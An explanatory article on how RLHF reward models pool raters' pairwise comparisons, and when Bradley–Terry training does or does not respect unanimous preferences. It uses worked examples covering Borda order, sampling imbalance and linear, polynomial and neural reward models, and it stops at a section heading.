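# Respecting unanimous preferences when human feedback is pooled, without comparing one person's gains with another's

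## What would it mean for a reward model to respect every rater?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a possible response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, build one by having many raters read pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair. They fit the reward model to all the raters' picks at once, then use its scores to train a language model that already writes fluent text but does not yet answer the way people want. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

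Raters often disagree, and then no single set of scores can match all their picks. A more modest aim is to score one response above another whenever every rater prefers it.

### From picks to scores

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first tune a pretrained language model on a small set of good example answers. They then gather comparisons of that model's responses and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

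The method is still widely used. Rawat calls RLHF the predominant way of aligning large language models, and Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (October 2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, describe reward models as the interface through which aggregated human preferences enter a language model. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as companies using it. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Rawat points out that it has the same problem of combining people's preferences.

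Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The Bradley–Terry model treats the score difference r(a) − r(b) as the log-odds that a rater picks a over b. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 for a means a chance of about 88 percent. Each recorded pick of a over b then adds the following amount to the training loss, the total that training tries to make small:

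log(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

A pick of a over b adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if a's score is higher by 2, and 2.13 if b's score is higher by 2. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss over all recorded picks.

Pooling here means that the total loss is summed over picks without regard to which rater made them. If two raters pick a over b and a third picks b over a, the loss on this pair alone is lowest when a's score exceeds b's by log 2, about 0.69, because the model then predicts a two-thirds chance for a. If all three pick a, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no finite best value, but the order is right. A real reward model, however, uses the same parameters to score all responses, so a change that improves the fit on one pair can worsen it on another.

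Small differences in score can lead to large differences in how often the language model produces each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of the last training stage. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r), where r is the response's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose two responses were equally likely before training, and one leads by the 0.69 that came from a two-to-one split among raters. With β = 1, the trained model produces them in the ratio 2 to 1. With β = 5, the ratio is 32 to 1, so the model rarely produces the response the dissenting rater preferred.

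### Why reward learning resembles voting

One way to read the Bradley–Terry model is that each response has a true quality, which raters report with some error. On this reading, a rater who disagrees with two others has made a mistake. That may be reasonable for a question with a checkable answer. It is much less convincing when raters disagree about tone, politics or how blunt a chatbot should be, because the dissenter may actually prefer the response they picked. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a reward model in such cases as both statistical estimation and preference aggregation, which means combining many individual rankings into one collective ranking.

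Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such aggregation, can help here, and Conitzer and colleagues made the general case for using it. In their view, training on data from diverse sources already amounts to "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". They give an example in which three voting rules pick three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Four voters rank the alternatives A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, and A wins. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, and B wins. Somebody has to choose the rule, and a developer who pools comparisons and minimises a loss has chosen one, perhaps without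 noticing.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out the limits of the parallel with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that each voter ranks all of them. A language model has endless possible responses, each rater sees a handful, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has rated. Dai and Fleisig therefore split the task into generalising from rated responses to new ones and deciding how to combine people's preferences, and found that research had concentrated almost entirely on generalising.

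Conitzer and colleagues distinguish raters from stakeholders, who are all the people the system will affect. Companies have often recruited raters through crowdwork platforms and contractors, and these raters may not resemble the stakeholders. Some stakeholders, such as small children, could hardly supply ratings and would need someone to speak for them.

### What the Pareto condition requires

The idea of honouring the preferences that everyone shares has an exact form, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Number the raters 1 to n, and write a ≻ᵢ b when rater i prefers a to b. A reward model r satisfies the Pareto condition if, for every pair of responses a and b:

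if a ≻ᵢ b for every rater i, then r(a) > r(b).

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls this requirement "Pareto optimality", and Halpern and colleagues call it unanimity. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect agreement is probably rare in practice, but they study it because a procedure that overrides it ignores the strongest signal of consensus raters can give. According to Ge and colleagues, every standard voting method meets the requirement. That is slightly too strong if one includes plurality, which ranks alternatives by their number of first places. Plurality leaves two alternatives tied when nobody puts either first, even if everybody prefers one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* accordingly lists it as violating the requirement.

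An example shows how much the condition requires. A user asks whether to lease or buy a car. Response a is a two-line answer, response b is a full page with a calculation, and response c is the same page with an arithmetic mistake. Three raters rank them as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | b | c |
| Ben | b | c | a |
| Chloe | b | a | c |

Ana likes short answers. Ben wants the full page, even with the mistake. All three raters prefer b to c, and they agree on no other pair, so the Pareto condition requires only that r(b) > r(c). Three of the six possible rankings satisfy it: a, b, c (Ana's); b, c, a (Ben's); and b, a, c (Chloe's). The condition is therefore a low minimum standard for respecting every rater, since a developer could meet it by copying Ana's ranking and ignoring Ben and Chloe completely.

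The Pareto condition doesn't require a reward model to follow majority preferences. Two of the three raters prefer b to a, and two prefer a to c. A reward model that ranks the responses a, b, c goes against the majority on a and b but still meets the condition. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Among the 23 voters above, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no scores can match all three preferences. Unanimous preferences never form a cycle as long as each rater's own ranking is consistent, so if each response could have any score, some set of scores would always respect every unanimous preference.

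The Pareto condition, which applies to a whole ranking, is also easy to confuse with Pareto optimality, which is a property of a single outcome. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change would benefit one person without making someone else worse off. If the three raters are the only people affected and their rankings track what is good for them, a and b are both Pareto-optimal, because moving from a to b hurts Ana and moving from b to a hurts Ben and Chloe. Response c is not, because b is better for everyone. A reward model that ranks the responses a, c, b violates the Pareto condition, even though its top response is Pareto-optimal. A chatbot that always gave the top response would never expose this, but the fault would matter if a were unavailable or the chatbot sampled among several responses.

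A reward model that passes does not guarantee good behaviour from the language model. If the language model was nine times as likely to produce c as b before training, and b's reward is higher than c's by 1 with β = 1, then by the formula above c is still more than three times as likely as b after training.

Dai and Fleisig state a more ambitious version of unanimity, which also covers people who never rated anything and responses that nobody has seen. If every person in the population prefers a to b by more than a margin ε, then a must score more than ε above b. The margin is there because very small preferences may not be worth tracking, but it requires "more than ε" to mean the same amount for Ana as for Ben, an assumption that the plain condition avoids.

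### Comparing one person with another

Economists call a claim of that kind an interpersonal comparison, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines two relevant kinds. A comparison of levels is a claim that one person in one situation is at least as well off as another person in some situation. For example, Ana is at least as well off with response b as Ben is with response a. A comparison of units is a claim about the relative size of people's gains and losses. For example, Ben gains twice as much from the switch from a to b as Ana loses. Helping the worst-off person requires comparisons of levels, while adding up gains and subtracting losses requires comparisons of units.

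A ranking contains neither. Ana's ranking records that she puts a above b, and it would look the same whether she cared enormously or hardly at all. Suppose, then, that each rater supplied a utility function, a number for each response that also expresses how large the person's own preferences are:

| Rater | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Chloe | 8 | 10 | 0 |

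These numbers do carry more information. For Ana, the step from b down to c is one and a half times as large as the step from a down to b. But if each function is fixed only up to its own scale and zero point, like a temperature reading that could be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, then we can multiply all of Ana's numbers by a positive constant, or add a constant to all of Ben's, without changing what they express. The totals are 18 for a and 26 for b. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 10 makes them 108 for a and 80 for b, so a now has the larger total although Ana's preferences have not changed. Comparing the level of the worst-off person has the same problem. The lowest number is 0 under a and 6 under b, which favours b. If we add 20 to each of Ben's numbers, the lowest is 8 under a and 6 under b, which favours a.

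After any such change, each rater's number for b is still higher than that rater's number for c, so the Pareto condition needs no interpersonal comparison.

A reward model's scores don't compare one rater's gains with another's, though they can appear to because they are numbers on one scale. In the example with a single pair, the lead of 0.69 reflected how the picks split, not how much anyone cared. Suppose that gains could be measured in a common unit. Two raters might each gain 1 from response a while the third loses 10, or the two might each gain 10 while the third loses 1. If all three simply pick what they prefer, both cases produce the same data and the same fitted score, yet response a lowers total welfare by 8 in the first case and raises it by 19 in the second. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that unless the chance of a pick rises linearly with the difference in a rater's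 utility, pooled comparisons cannot reliably identify the response with the higher total, even with only two responses.

Raters' picks are enough to identify a unanimous preference. Pooled training preserves these preferences when each response can have any score, because the fitted ranking then follows the Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the others. Reward models in use can't assign scores this freely. A further question is how much a training rule can settle without comparing people's gains. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits what rankings alone can support, and some theorists look for wider agreement in extended preferences, which are preferences about being one person in one outcome rather than another person in another. The chatbot also has to answer when stakeholders conflict. Ana wants two lines and Ben wants a page, so unanimity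 can't determine which length to give.

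## If all raters prefer one response, does pooled training score it higher?

Yes, if raters compare the responses in a balanced way and each response's score can be set freely rather than computed from limited features. If the comparisons are unbalanced, pooled training can score a response far below one that every rater likes less, even when scores are set freely.

### Why balanced comparisons work

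Take one prompt with m responses. Suppose that every rater compares every pair once, and write p(a, j) for the share of raters who pick a over j. Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for the chance of winning that the Bradley–Terry model gives a response with a lead of t. Averaged over the raters, the pair a, j adds this amount to the loss:

−p(a, j) · log σ(r(a) − r(j)) − p(j, a) · log σ(r(j) − r(a))

If r(a) rises slightly, this amount changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(j)) − p(a, j), which is a's predicted share of wins against j minus its actual share. At the minimum of the total loss, these rates must add up to zero over all the other responses j. So for every response a,

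Σⱼ σ(r(a) − r(j)) = Σⱼ p(a, j).

Training thus makes each response's predicted total wins equal its actual total, though predicted and actual wins may still differ for individual pairs. The actual total for response a is its Borda score multiplied by m − 1.

Adding one half to both sides shows that scores follow Borda order. One half equals σ(0), the term for comparing a with itself, so the left side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(j)) over all m responses, including a. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher total of wins must have a higher score.

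We still need to check that Borda order obeys the Pareto condition. Suppose every rater prefers a to b, and let j be any third response. If each rater's ranking is consistent, anyone who prefers b to j also prefers a to j, so p(a, j) is at least p(b, j). Since every rater prefers a to b, p(a, b) = 1 and p(b, a) = 0. Hence a's total exceeds b's by at least 1, and r(a) > r(b).

In the example about leasing a car, the full page b wins two thirds of its comparisons with the short answer a and all of its comparisons with the faulty page c, so its win rates total 1.67. The totals for a and c are 1 and 0.33. Only differences between scores matter, so we can fix r(a) at 0, and the best-fitting scores are then about 1.15 for b and −1.15 for c. The model therefore scores b above c, in line with the raters' unanimous preference. But it gives b only a 91 percent chance of beating c, and it gives b a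 76 percent chance of beating a although only 67 percent of the raters prefer b. These two errors offset each other, so b's predicted total is still 1.67.

The matching of totals is an old result that Halpern and colleagues trace to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Early versions assumed that the picks came from a Bradley–Terry model, but there is no reason to expect this when raters have different preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link to Borda order for RLHF without this assumption. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. For direct preference optimization, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one also follows Borda order.

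Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation. Each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was that number. At 0.8 and above, a hidden coin flip set its utility to either double the number or zero. Average utility therefore rises steadily throughout, but the Borda score falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because the alternatives above that point lose to nearly everything half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score and departed from average utility.

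### How much the argument can bear

The argument still holds when raters make mistakes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, model each rater as having a private utility for each response and choosing between two responses with Bradley–Terry noise. If every rater has a higher utility for a than for b, then every rater is more likely to pick a over any third response than to pick b over it. This is also true on average across raters, so a still has a higher Borda score than b.

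Raters also don't have to see every response equally often. Halpern and colleagues draw both responses in a comparison independently from one distribution, so some responses appear more often than others. Scores then follow a Borda score that gives more weight to opponents that appear more often. Since a does at least as well as b against each opponent, reweighting the opponents can't put b ahead.

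Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. If everyone prefers a to b, Copeland ranks a above b too, because a wins every majority contest that b wins and also beats b.

A preference held by only a majority has no such protection. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) give an example in which a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The best-fitting scores are 0.32 for b, 0 for a and −1.26 for c, so b finishes above a even though the majority prefers a. Ge and colleagues say that the majority failures in that paper depend strongly on unequal numbers of comparisons. In this example, however, b would still finish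 above a if each pair were compared equally often, because b's shares of wins add up to 1.31 and a's to 1.2.

### What regularisation adds

The derivation assumed that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. It has none if no rater ever picks another response over a, just as with a single pair on which all raters agree. Noothigattu and colleagues state the condition using a graph with an arrow from one response to another whenever the first has beaten the second at least once. Finite best scores exist exactly when, within each group of responses linked by comparisons, a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. The car example meets this condition because Ben picked c over a and Ana picked a over b, which gives a path from c to b even though nobody picked c over b.

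Siththaranjan and colleagues handle the remaining cases by regularisation, adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. With any positive λ there is exactly one best set of scores, and it is finite. The penalty adds λt to the function f above, which still rises with t and is still the same for every response, so the scores still follow Borda order. If there are only two responses and everyone prefers a, then a scores higher for any positive λ, and λ affects only the size of its lead. That lead is about 2.1 with λ = 0.1 and about 3.9 with λ = 0.01.

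This depends on raters comparing all pairs equally often. The penalty pulls every score towards zero, and a response with few comparisons has little data to counter that pull. Suppose all raters rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and the data contain 100 picks of b over c but only one of a over b and one of a over c. With λ = 1 and the loss summed over these 102 picks, the best scores are about 1.53 for b, 0.74 for a and −2.26 for c. So b scores higher than a, even though every rater prefers a to b and every pick matches the raters' ranking. With λ = 0.01, a scores higher than b. Independent draws from one distribution could produce these counts if a were a hundred times rarer than b and c. Halpern and colleagues use no penalty, so their result's tolerance for rare responses shouldn't be assumed to hold for regularised training.

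### An exact condition on the data

The Borda theorem describes an ideal dataset. Noothigattu and colleagues instead prove a result about the counts that a developer actually has. Write #(a, b) for the number of recorded picks of a over b. Their version of the Pareto condition applies to a pair a, b when

- #(a, b) > #(b, a), and
- for every other response x, #(a, x) > #(b, x) and #(x, a) < #(x, b).

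If a beats b more often than it loses to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response, then a's fitted score is at least as high as b's. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this for any model in which the chance of winning rises strictly with the difference in scores. Such models include Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller, the latter of which uses normally distributed noise.

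Suppose the scores that minimize the training loss put b above a. Swapping the two scores would give the higher one to a, which has more wins and fewer losses, and leave everything else unchanged. This would lower the training loss, so the original scores couldn't have minimized it. The argument doesn't rule out a tie, so it shows only that a scores at least as high as b. With the Bradley–Terry loss a tie is impossible, because if the two scores were equal, raising a's slightly and lowering b's slightly would reduce the loss.

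The condition does not involve raters. Noothigattu and colleagues connect it to unanimity by assuming that each rater answers with some noise and that the number of comparisons grows. Under these assumptions, if every rater has a higher utility for a than for b, the counts meet the condition with high probability. This holds only if a and b are compared with each x about equally often. If raters often compare x with b but hardly ever with a, b can collect more wins over x just because it is compared with x more often.

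The paper first considers a simpler condition, that a should score at least as high as b whenever the data contain picks of a over b and none of b over a. Noothigattu and colleagues reject it as too strict. In their example, raters pick a over b 100 times, b over c once, and c over a once. The condition would force all three scores to be equal, but it seems more sensible to put a above b and override the two stray picks. That is reasonable if the cycle comes from noise, but a cycle can also come from consistent raters who all agree on one of its pairs.

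### How uneven sampling reverses a unanimous preference

Suppose half the raters rank the responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, a, b, so everyone prefers a to b. The developer asks only the first half to compare b with c and only the second half to compare a with c, and collects few direct comparisons of a with b.

| Pair | Who sees it | Records |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | one rater from either half | 1 pick of a over b |
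| b, c | first half only | 10 picks of b over c |
| a, c | second half only | 10 picks of c over a |

Every rater answers honestly and without error. Pooled together, the 21 records form a cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a. The total loss is

log(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) + 10 log(1 + exp(r(c) − r(b))) + 10 log(1 + exp(r(a) − r(c))).

The two larger groups of records are the same size, so at the minimum b leads c by the same amount as c leads a. Call this amount x and set r(c) = 0, which makes r(b) = x and r(a) = −x. Now apply the matching of totals to a, counting records instead of shares. It has one actual win, over b. Its predicted wins are σ(−2x) from its single comparison with b and 10σ(−x) from its ten with c. So

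σ(−2x) + 10σ(−x) = 1.

The solution is x = 2.21, where the first term is about 0.012 and the second about 0.988. The scores are therefore −2.21 for a, 0 for c and 2.21 for b, so **b scores about 4.4 above a**. Under the fitted model, the chance that a beats b is about 1 percent, although every rater would pick a. If the language model was equally likely to produce either response before training, after the last training stage with β = 1 it produces b about 83 times as often as a.

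The loss at these scores is about 6.5. If a must score at least as high as b, the lowest possible loss is 14.6, reached when all three responses have the same score. Training therefore gets a lower loss by fitting twenty of the records and getting the remaining one, the single record of a over b, badly wrong.

The result would have been very different if both halves had compared all three pairs equally often. Then a would beat b every time, and the other two pairs would split evenly. The best-fitting scores would be about 0.76 for a, 0 for c and −0.76 for b, so a would lead b by about 1.5.

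Collecting more data in the same proportions, such as 100, 1,000 and 1,000 records, doesn't change the best scores. More direct comparisons of a with b do help. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a general monotonicity theorem which shows that, under mild conditions that Bradley–Terry meets, an extra pick of a over b never lowers a's score relative to any other response and never raises b's. But b stays ahead until there are ten picks of a over b, when all three responses tie. Equal numbers of records on every pair are therefore not enough to satisfy the Pareto condition here, because different people still answered the questions about c.

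Showing each pair to the same people isn't enough either. Suppose ten raters rank four responses c, a, b, d from best to worst, another ten rank them d, c, a, b, and ten more rank them a, b, d, c. All thirty prefer a to b, but they compare only a with c, c with d, and d with b. Twenty prefer c to a, twenty prefer d to c, and twenty prefer b to d. Each split puts the preferred response's score 0.69 higher, so b scores 2.1 above a. If three raters also compare a with b directly, b still leads by 1.1, and the lead disappears only when ten do. A developer could collect data like this by having raters compare each new model's answer only with the previous model's.

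### What data collection would have to guarantee

The two examples point to separate requirements. The choice of raters for a comparison must not depend on the pair being compared, and the pairs raters see must follow a balanced plan. One such plan is to compare every pair equally often. Another, if the developer uses no penalty on scores, is to draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution.

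These requirements apply only within each prompt. A developer can send all medical questions to doctors without reversing a unanimous preference, because if all raters prefer a response, all the doctors do too, though this choice does change whose disagreements count. A reversal can happen when different raters compare different pairs of responses to the same prompt, for example because the developer shows some pairs to doctors and others to patients, or lets raters skip pairs they find awkward.

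The simplest safeguard is to have each rater rank all the collected responses to a prompt, then convert each ranking into pairwise comparisons. Every rater then contributes each pair exactly once, so the data are balanced whoever the raters are. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert rankings this way. However, this method requires more effort from raters. Comparing N responses pair by pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten responses, whereas the random pairing in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) used N/2 per round, or five.

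Random assignment is cheaper, but it balances the data only on average, so it needs enough raters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in each response's observed share of wins when randomly chosen users each label a few randomly drawn pairs. In this bound, extra users always help, but extra labels from the same user stop helping after a certain point, which is around 100 labels per user with ten equally likely responses. The bound applies to observed win shares, not to the scores of a trained reward model, but it still shows why a long list of responses is harder to handle. If all m responses are equally likely and comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the derivation above guarantees a unanimously preferred response a lead of only 1/m in its share of wins, which is 0.1 for ten responses and 0.001 for a thousand. Sampling error has to be smaller than this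 lead for the observed shares to rank the responses correctly.

Actual feedback is much sparser than this and, as Halpern and colleagues note, comes from a small subset of evaluators. If a prompt has only two responses, free scores can't reverse a unanimous preference between them, because there is no third response to affect their scores. But free scores can't be extended to the unrated responses that a reward model also has to score. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that even a linear reward can produce every set of score differences among three responses, provided that their features don't lie on a single line. With complete comparisons of those three, any finite best fit respects unanimous preferences. With a fixed number of features, a linear reward quickly loses this freedom as the number of responses grows.

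## Why can a reward model reverse a unanimous preference?

A reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so ranking one pair the way every rater does can worsen the fit on other pairs. The loss may then be lowest when the model reverses the raters' unanimous preference. This can happen even when every rater compares every pair of responses once, which would be enough to preserve unanimous preferences if each response's score could be set independently.

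### Scores computed from features

Ge and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind. They describe each response by a list of numbers, its features. A reward is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the score is the weighted sum

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

which mathematicians call the inner product of w and x. The weights can be pictured as an arrow, and the score then measures how far a response lies in the arrow's direction. Each rater also has a direction and ranks responses by it. The developer sees the rankings but not the directions.

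In many reward models, as Dong and colleagues describe them, a pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final part turns the embedding into a score. The reward is linear if the embedding stays fixed and the final part is a weighted sum. In practice, developers usually train both parts together, so the linear model is a simplification.

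A linear reward can't produce every ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example of three responses described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest value to lowest, a negative weight reverses that order, and no weight produces any of the other four rankings. If every rater put the middle response first, no linear reward could rank it first.

Ge and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that each rater's ranking comes from some direction. Any one rater's direction then gives a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, but this does not guarantee that training will find such a reward.

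### When training chooses the wrong weights

Ge and colleagues prove that it may not. When a rater picks a over b, the training loss grows by some penalty ℓ(t), where t = r(b) − r(a). For the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). Their Theorem 3.1 applies to any ℓ that meets two conditions:

- some value of t gives a penalty below ℓ(0), and
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

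A convex loss has a graph that never bends downwards, so each further step in the wrong direction increases the loss by at least as much as the one before. The first condition excludes losses that are already at their minimum when all responses have the same score. The Bradley–Terry loss and two common alternatives, the exponential and hinge losses, meet both conditions. For every such loss, there are responses and raters for which the best-fitting linear reward violates the Pareto condition. The raters in the theorem already rank all the responses, so more comparisons from the same people wouldn't prevent the violation.

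The counterexample starts with three responses. For illustration, the first feature is length and the second is accuracy, both measured from some baseline, though features in a real embedding rarely have such clear meanings.

| Response | Features | Score for direction (1, 1) | Score for direction (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Sixty percent of the raters have direction (1, 1). They like long and accurate answers and rank the responses a, b, c. The other 40 percent have direction (−1, 0). They want short answers, don't care about accuracy, and rank the responses c, b, a. So 60 percent pick the longer response in every pair.

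A lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for the longer response would fit each pair best on its own. The three pairs can't all have this lead, because a's lead over c is the sum of a's lead over b and b's lead over c. The best compromise puts a ahead of b and b ahead of c by about 0.27 each. Response a is one unit longer than b and equally accurate, so the weight on length must be about 0.27. Response b is also one unit longer than c, so the same weight accounts for the whole of the second gap. The best weights are therefore about 0.27 on length and 0 on accuracy.

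A response c′ = (−ε, 2ε), where ε is a small positive number, is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than c. Raters with direction (1, 1) score it at −ε + 2ε = ε, and raters with direction (−1, 0) also score it at ε. Both groups score c at 0, so everyone prefers c′. But the reward model's learned weights, (0.27, 0), give c′ a score of −0.27ε, which is lower than c's score, because they reward length and ignore accuracy.

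Adding c′ to the data also changes the best weights, so Ge and colleagues add a close copy of every response, which here gives a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1) and c′. Each original comparison then appears four times in nearly the same form. The only new comparisons are between a response and its own copy, and these hardly affect the loss because the two scores are almost equal whatever the weights. The best weights therefore approach (0.27, 0) again as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01 they are about (0.26, 0.02), and c′ scores 0.002 below c. The reversal disappears once ε exceeds about 0.04.

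Nasipuri and colleagues point out a slip in the published proof. The proof places its copy of c at (−ε, δε), with δ between 0 and 1, and gives the larger group the direction (1, 1). That group would then give the copy a negative score, (δ − 1)ε, and prefer c. The theorem still holds, and one way to correct the proof is to give the larger group the direction (1, t), with t greater than 1/δ, which produces the ranking that the rest of the proof needs. The version above keeps the direction and moves the copy instead.

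In the same example, the trained reward model also violates majority preferences. The larger group is a majority, and a linear reward can produce its ranking, but training produces a different one.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training preserves unanimous preferences when scores are free, but Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, every rule that uses only the winner of each vote sometimes violates the Pareto condition. In their proof, no linear reward can match all the majorities, so the rule has to go against at least one. A 51 percent majority and a unanimous one can't be told apart from the winners alone. Whichever majority the rule overrides, some set of raters who would have produced the same winners was unanimous on that pair.

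### Why disagreement on other pairs matters

If all raters agreed on every pair, training could keep lowering the loss by lengthening the weight vector in the direction they share. Disagreement prevents this because when some raters pick a over b and others pick b over a, the loss has one term that grows with a's lead and another that grows with b's, so a large lead either way raises the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that if the feature differences within disputed pairs span the whole feature space, these terms limit the length of the weight vector, much as an explicit constraint would.

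Training has to divide the weight vector's limited length among the features. A comparison has more influence on this division if many others point in the same direction, or if its two responses have very different features. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence, because even the best possible weights would separate their scores only slightly.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that an explicit limit on the length of the weight vector can cause a reversal even with a single rater, when there is no disagreement to resolve. Suppose the rater's direction is (0.5, 1), and the responses are x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (−0.1, 0.1). The rater scores them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so ranks them x, z, y. If the weight vector must have length 1, the loss is lowest at weights of about (0.998, 0.055). These weights give z a score of −0.09 and y a score of 0, so the reward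 model ranks y above z, although the rater prefers z.

The reversal happens because x is far from both y and z, almost entirely along the first feature. Putting nearly all the weight on that feature fits the two comparisons that involve x well. The rater's own direction, scaled down to length 1, ranks all three options correctly, but its loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the weights that minimize the loss under the length limit. Without that limit, training could lengthen the rater's direction indefinitely, which would drive the loss towards zero and give the correct order.

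This is a different problem from uneven sampling. In the example with a, b, c and their copies, all raters compare every pair, and each pair counts equally. In most pairs, however, one response is longer, and 60 percent of the raters pick it. The raters are unanimous on only one pair in fifteen, and with ε = 0.01 its two responses are 0.02 apart, while a and b are 1 apart.

### Would a more flexible model help?

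A nonlinear reward model might give c′ a higher score without disturbing the other scores. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for two families of models more flexible than linear ones, no fixed amount of flexibility is enough in every case.

The first family is polynomials, which add terms such as x₁² and x₁x₂ to the weighted sum. For any degree D, Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example with three raters and D(D + 1) + 2 responses, each with two features, in which every best-fitting polynomial of degree D or less reverses a unanimous preference. The example has 4 responses for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. The result requires a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and rising at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

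In the construction, two raters care only about having more of the first feature, and the third cares only about having more of the second. The third rater disagrees with the other two on every pair except c₀ and c₁.

1. Treat c₀ and c₁ as the same response, and find the scores that would fit best if all scores were free.
2. Place the responses so that the simple reward −x₁ − x₂ gives exactly these scores.
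3. Put D + 1 of the responses on each of D parallel lines. A polynomial of degree D or less that is zero at D + 1 points of a line is zero along the whole line, and one that is zero on all D lines and at c₁, which lies off them, is zero everywhere. So no other polynomial of that degree can match the best scores.
4. Move c₀ slightly, so that it has a little more of both features than c₁. All three raters now prefer c₀, but −x₁ − x₂ has gone down.

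If the move is small enough, the best polynomial stays close to −x₁ − x₂ and still scores c₁ above c₀.

Training settles on a reward that falls in both features, even though every rater wants more of one of them, because the reward model uses a low value of the second feature as a proxy for what the majority likes. Along each of the lines, a response with more of the first feature has much less of the second, so the proxy works on the disputed pairs, but it fails on the pair where everyone agrees.

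The second family consists of neural networks with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer, called a ReLU unit, computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With two features, the score is a surface of flat pieces that meet along straight folds, at most one per unit. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a network with any fixed number of units, from two upwards, can still violate the Pareto condition. Their construction uses 27 responses for two units and 1,683 for ten.

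The proof has to rule out a network that uses a fold to treat the unanimous pair as a special case. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore build a network whose folds are all parallel and which gives the best free scores. They place so many responses between its folds that any rival network must have a flat piece containing at least three of them that are not in a line. Three such points determine the slope of that piece. They choose the slopes so that a rival can reproduce them all only with parallel folds, which leaves no fold free to bend the surface near the unanimous pair. Every best network therefore slopes the wrong way there, and this remains true when the two responses are close enough together.

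Unlike the first theorem, the second requires every parameter to lie between −W and W, and it guarantees a violation for some finite W that depends on the number of units. The bound ensures that a best network exists and that the set of best networks changes gradually as the two responses move apart. The proof also works for any larger finite W, though the responses may then have to be closer together. It doesn't cover networks whose parameters can be of unlimited size.

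Both theorems show that for each fixed model, some set of responses causes a violation. They don't determine how the model does on any particular set, so flexibility can still help. If a developer fixes the responses before choosing the model, and no two responses have the same features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each response any score. With balanced comparisons, a finite best fit then respects unanimous preferences again.

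Neither theorem covers large language models. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to networks of any fixed depth and width built on a fixed embedding, and to fixed-architecture transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Their theorems also describe the model with the lowest loss, and training may stop at a different one.

### Finer features expose more disagreement

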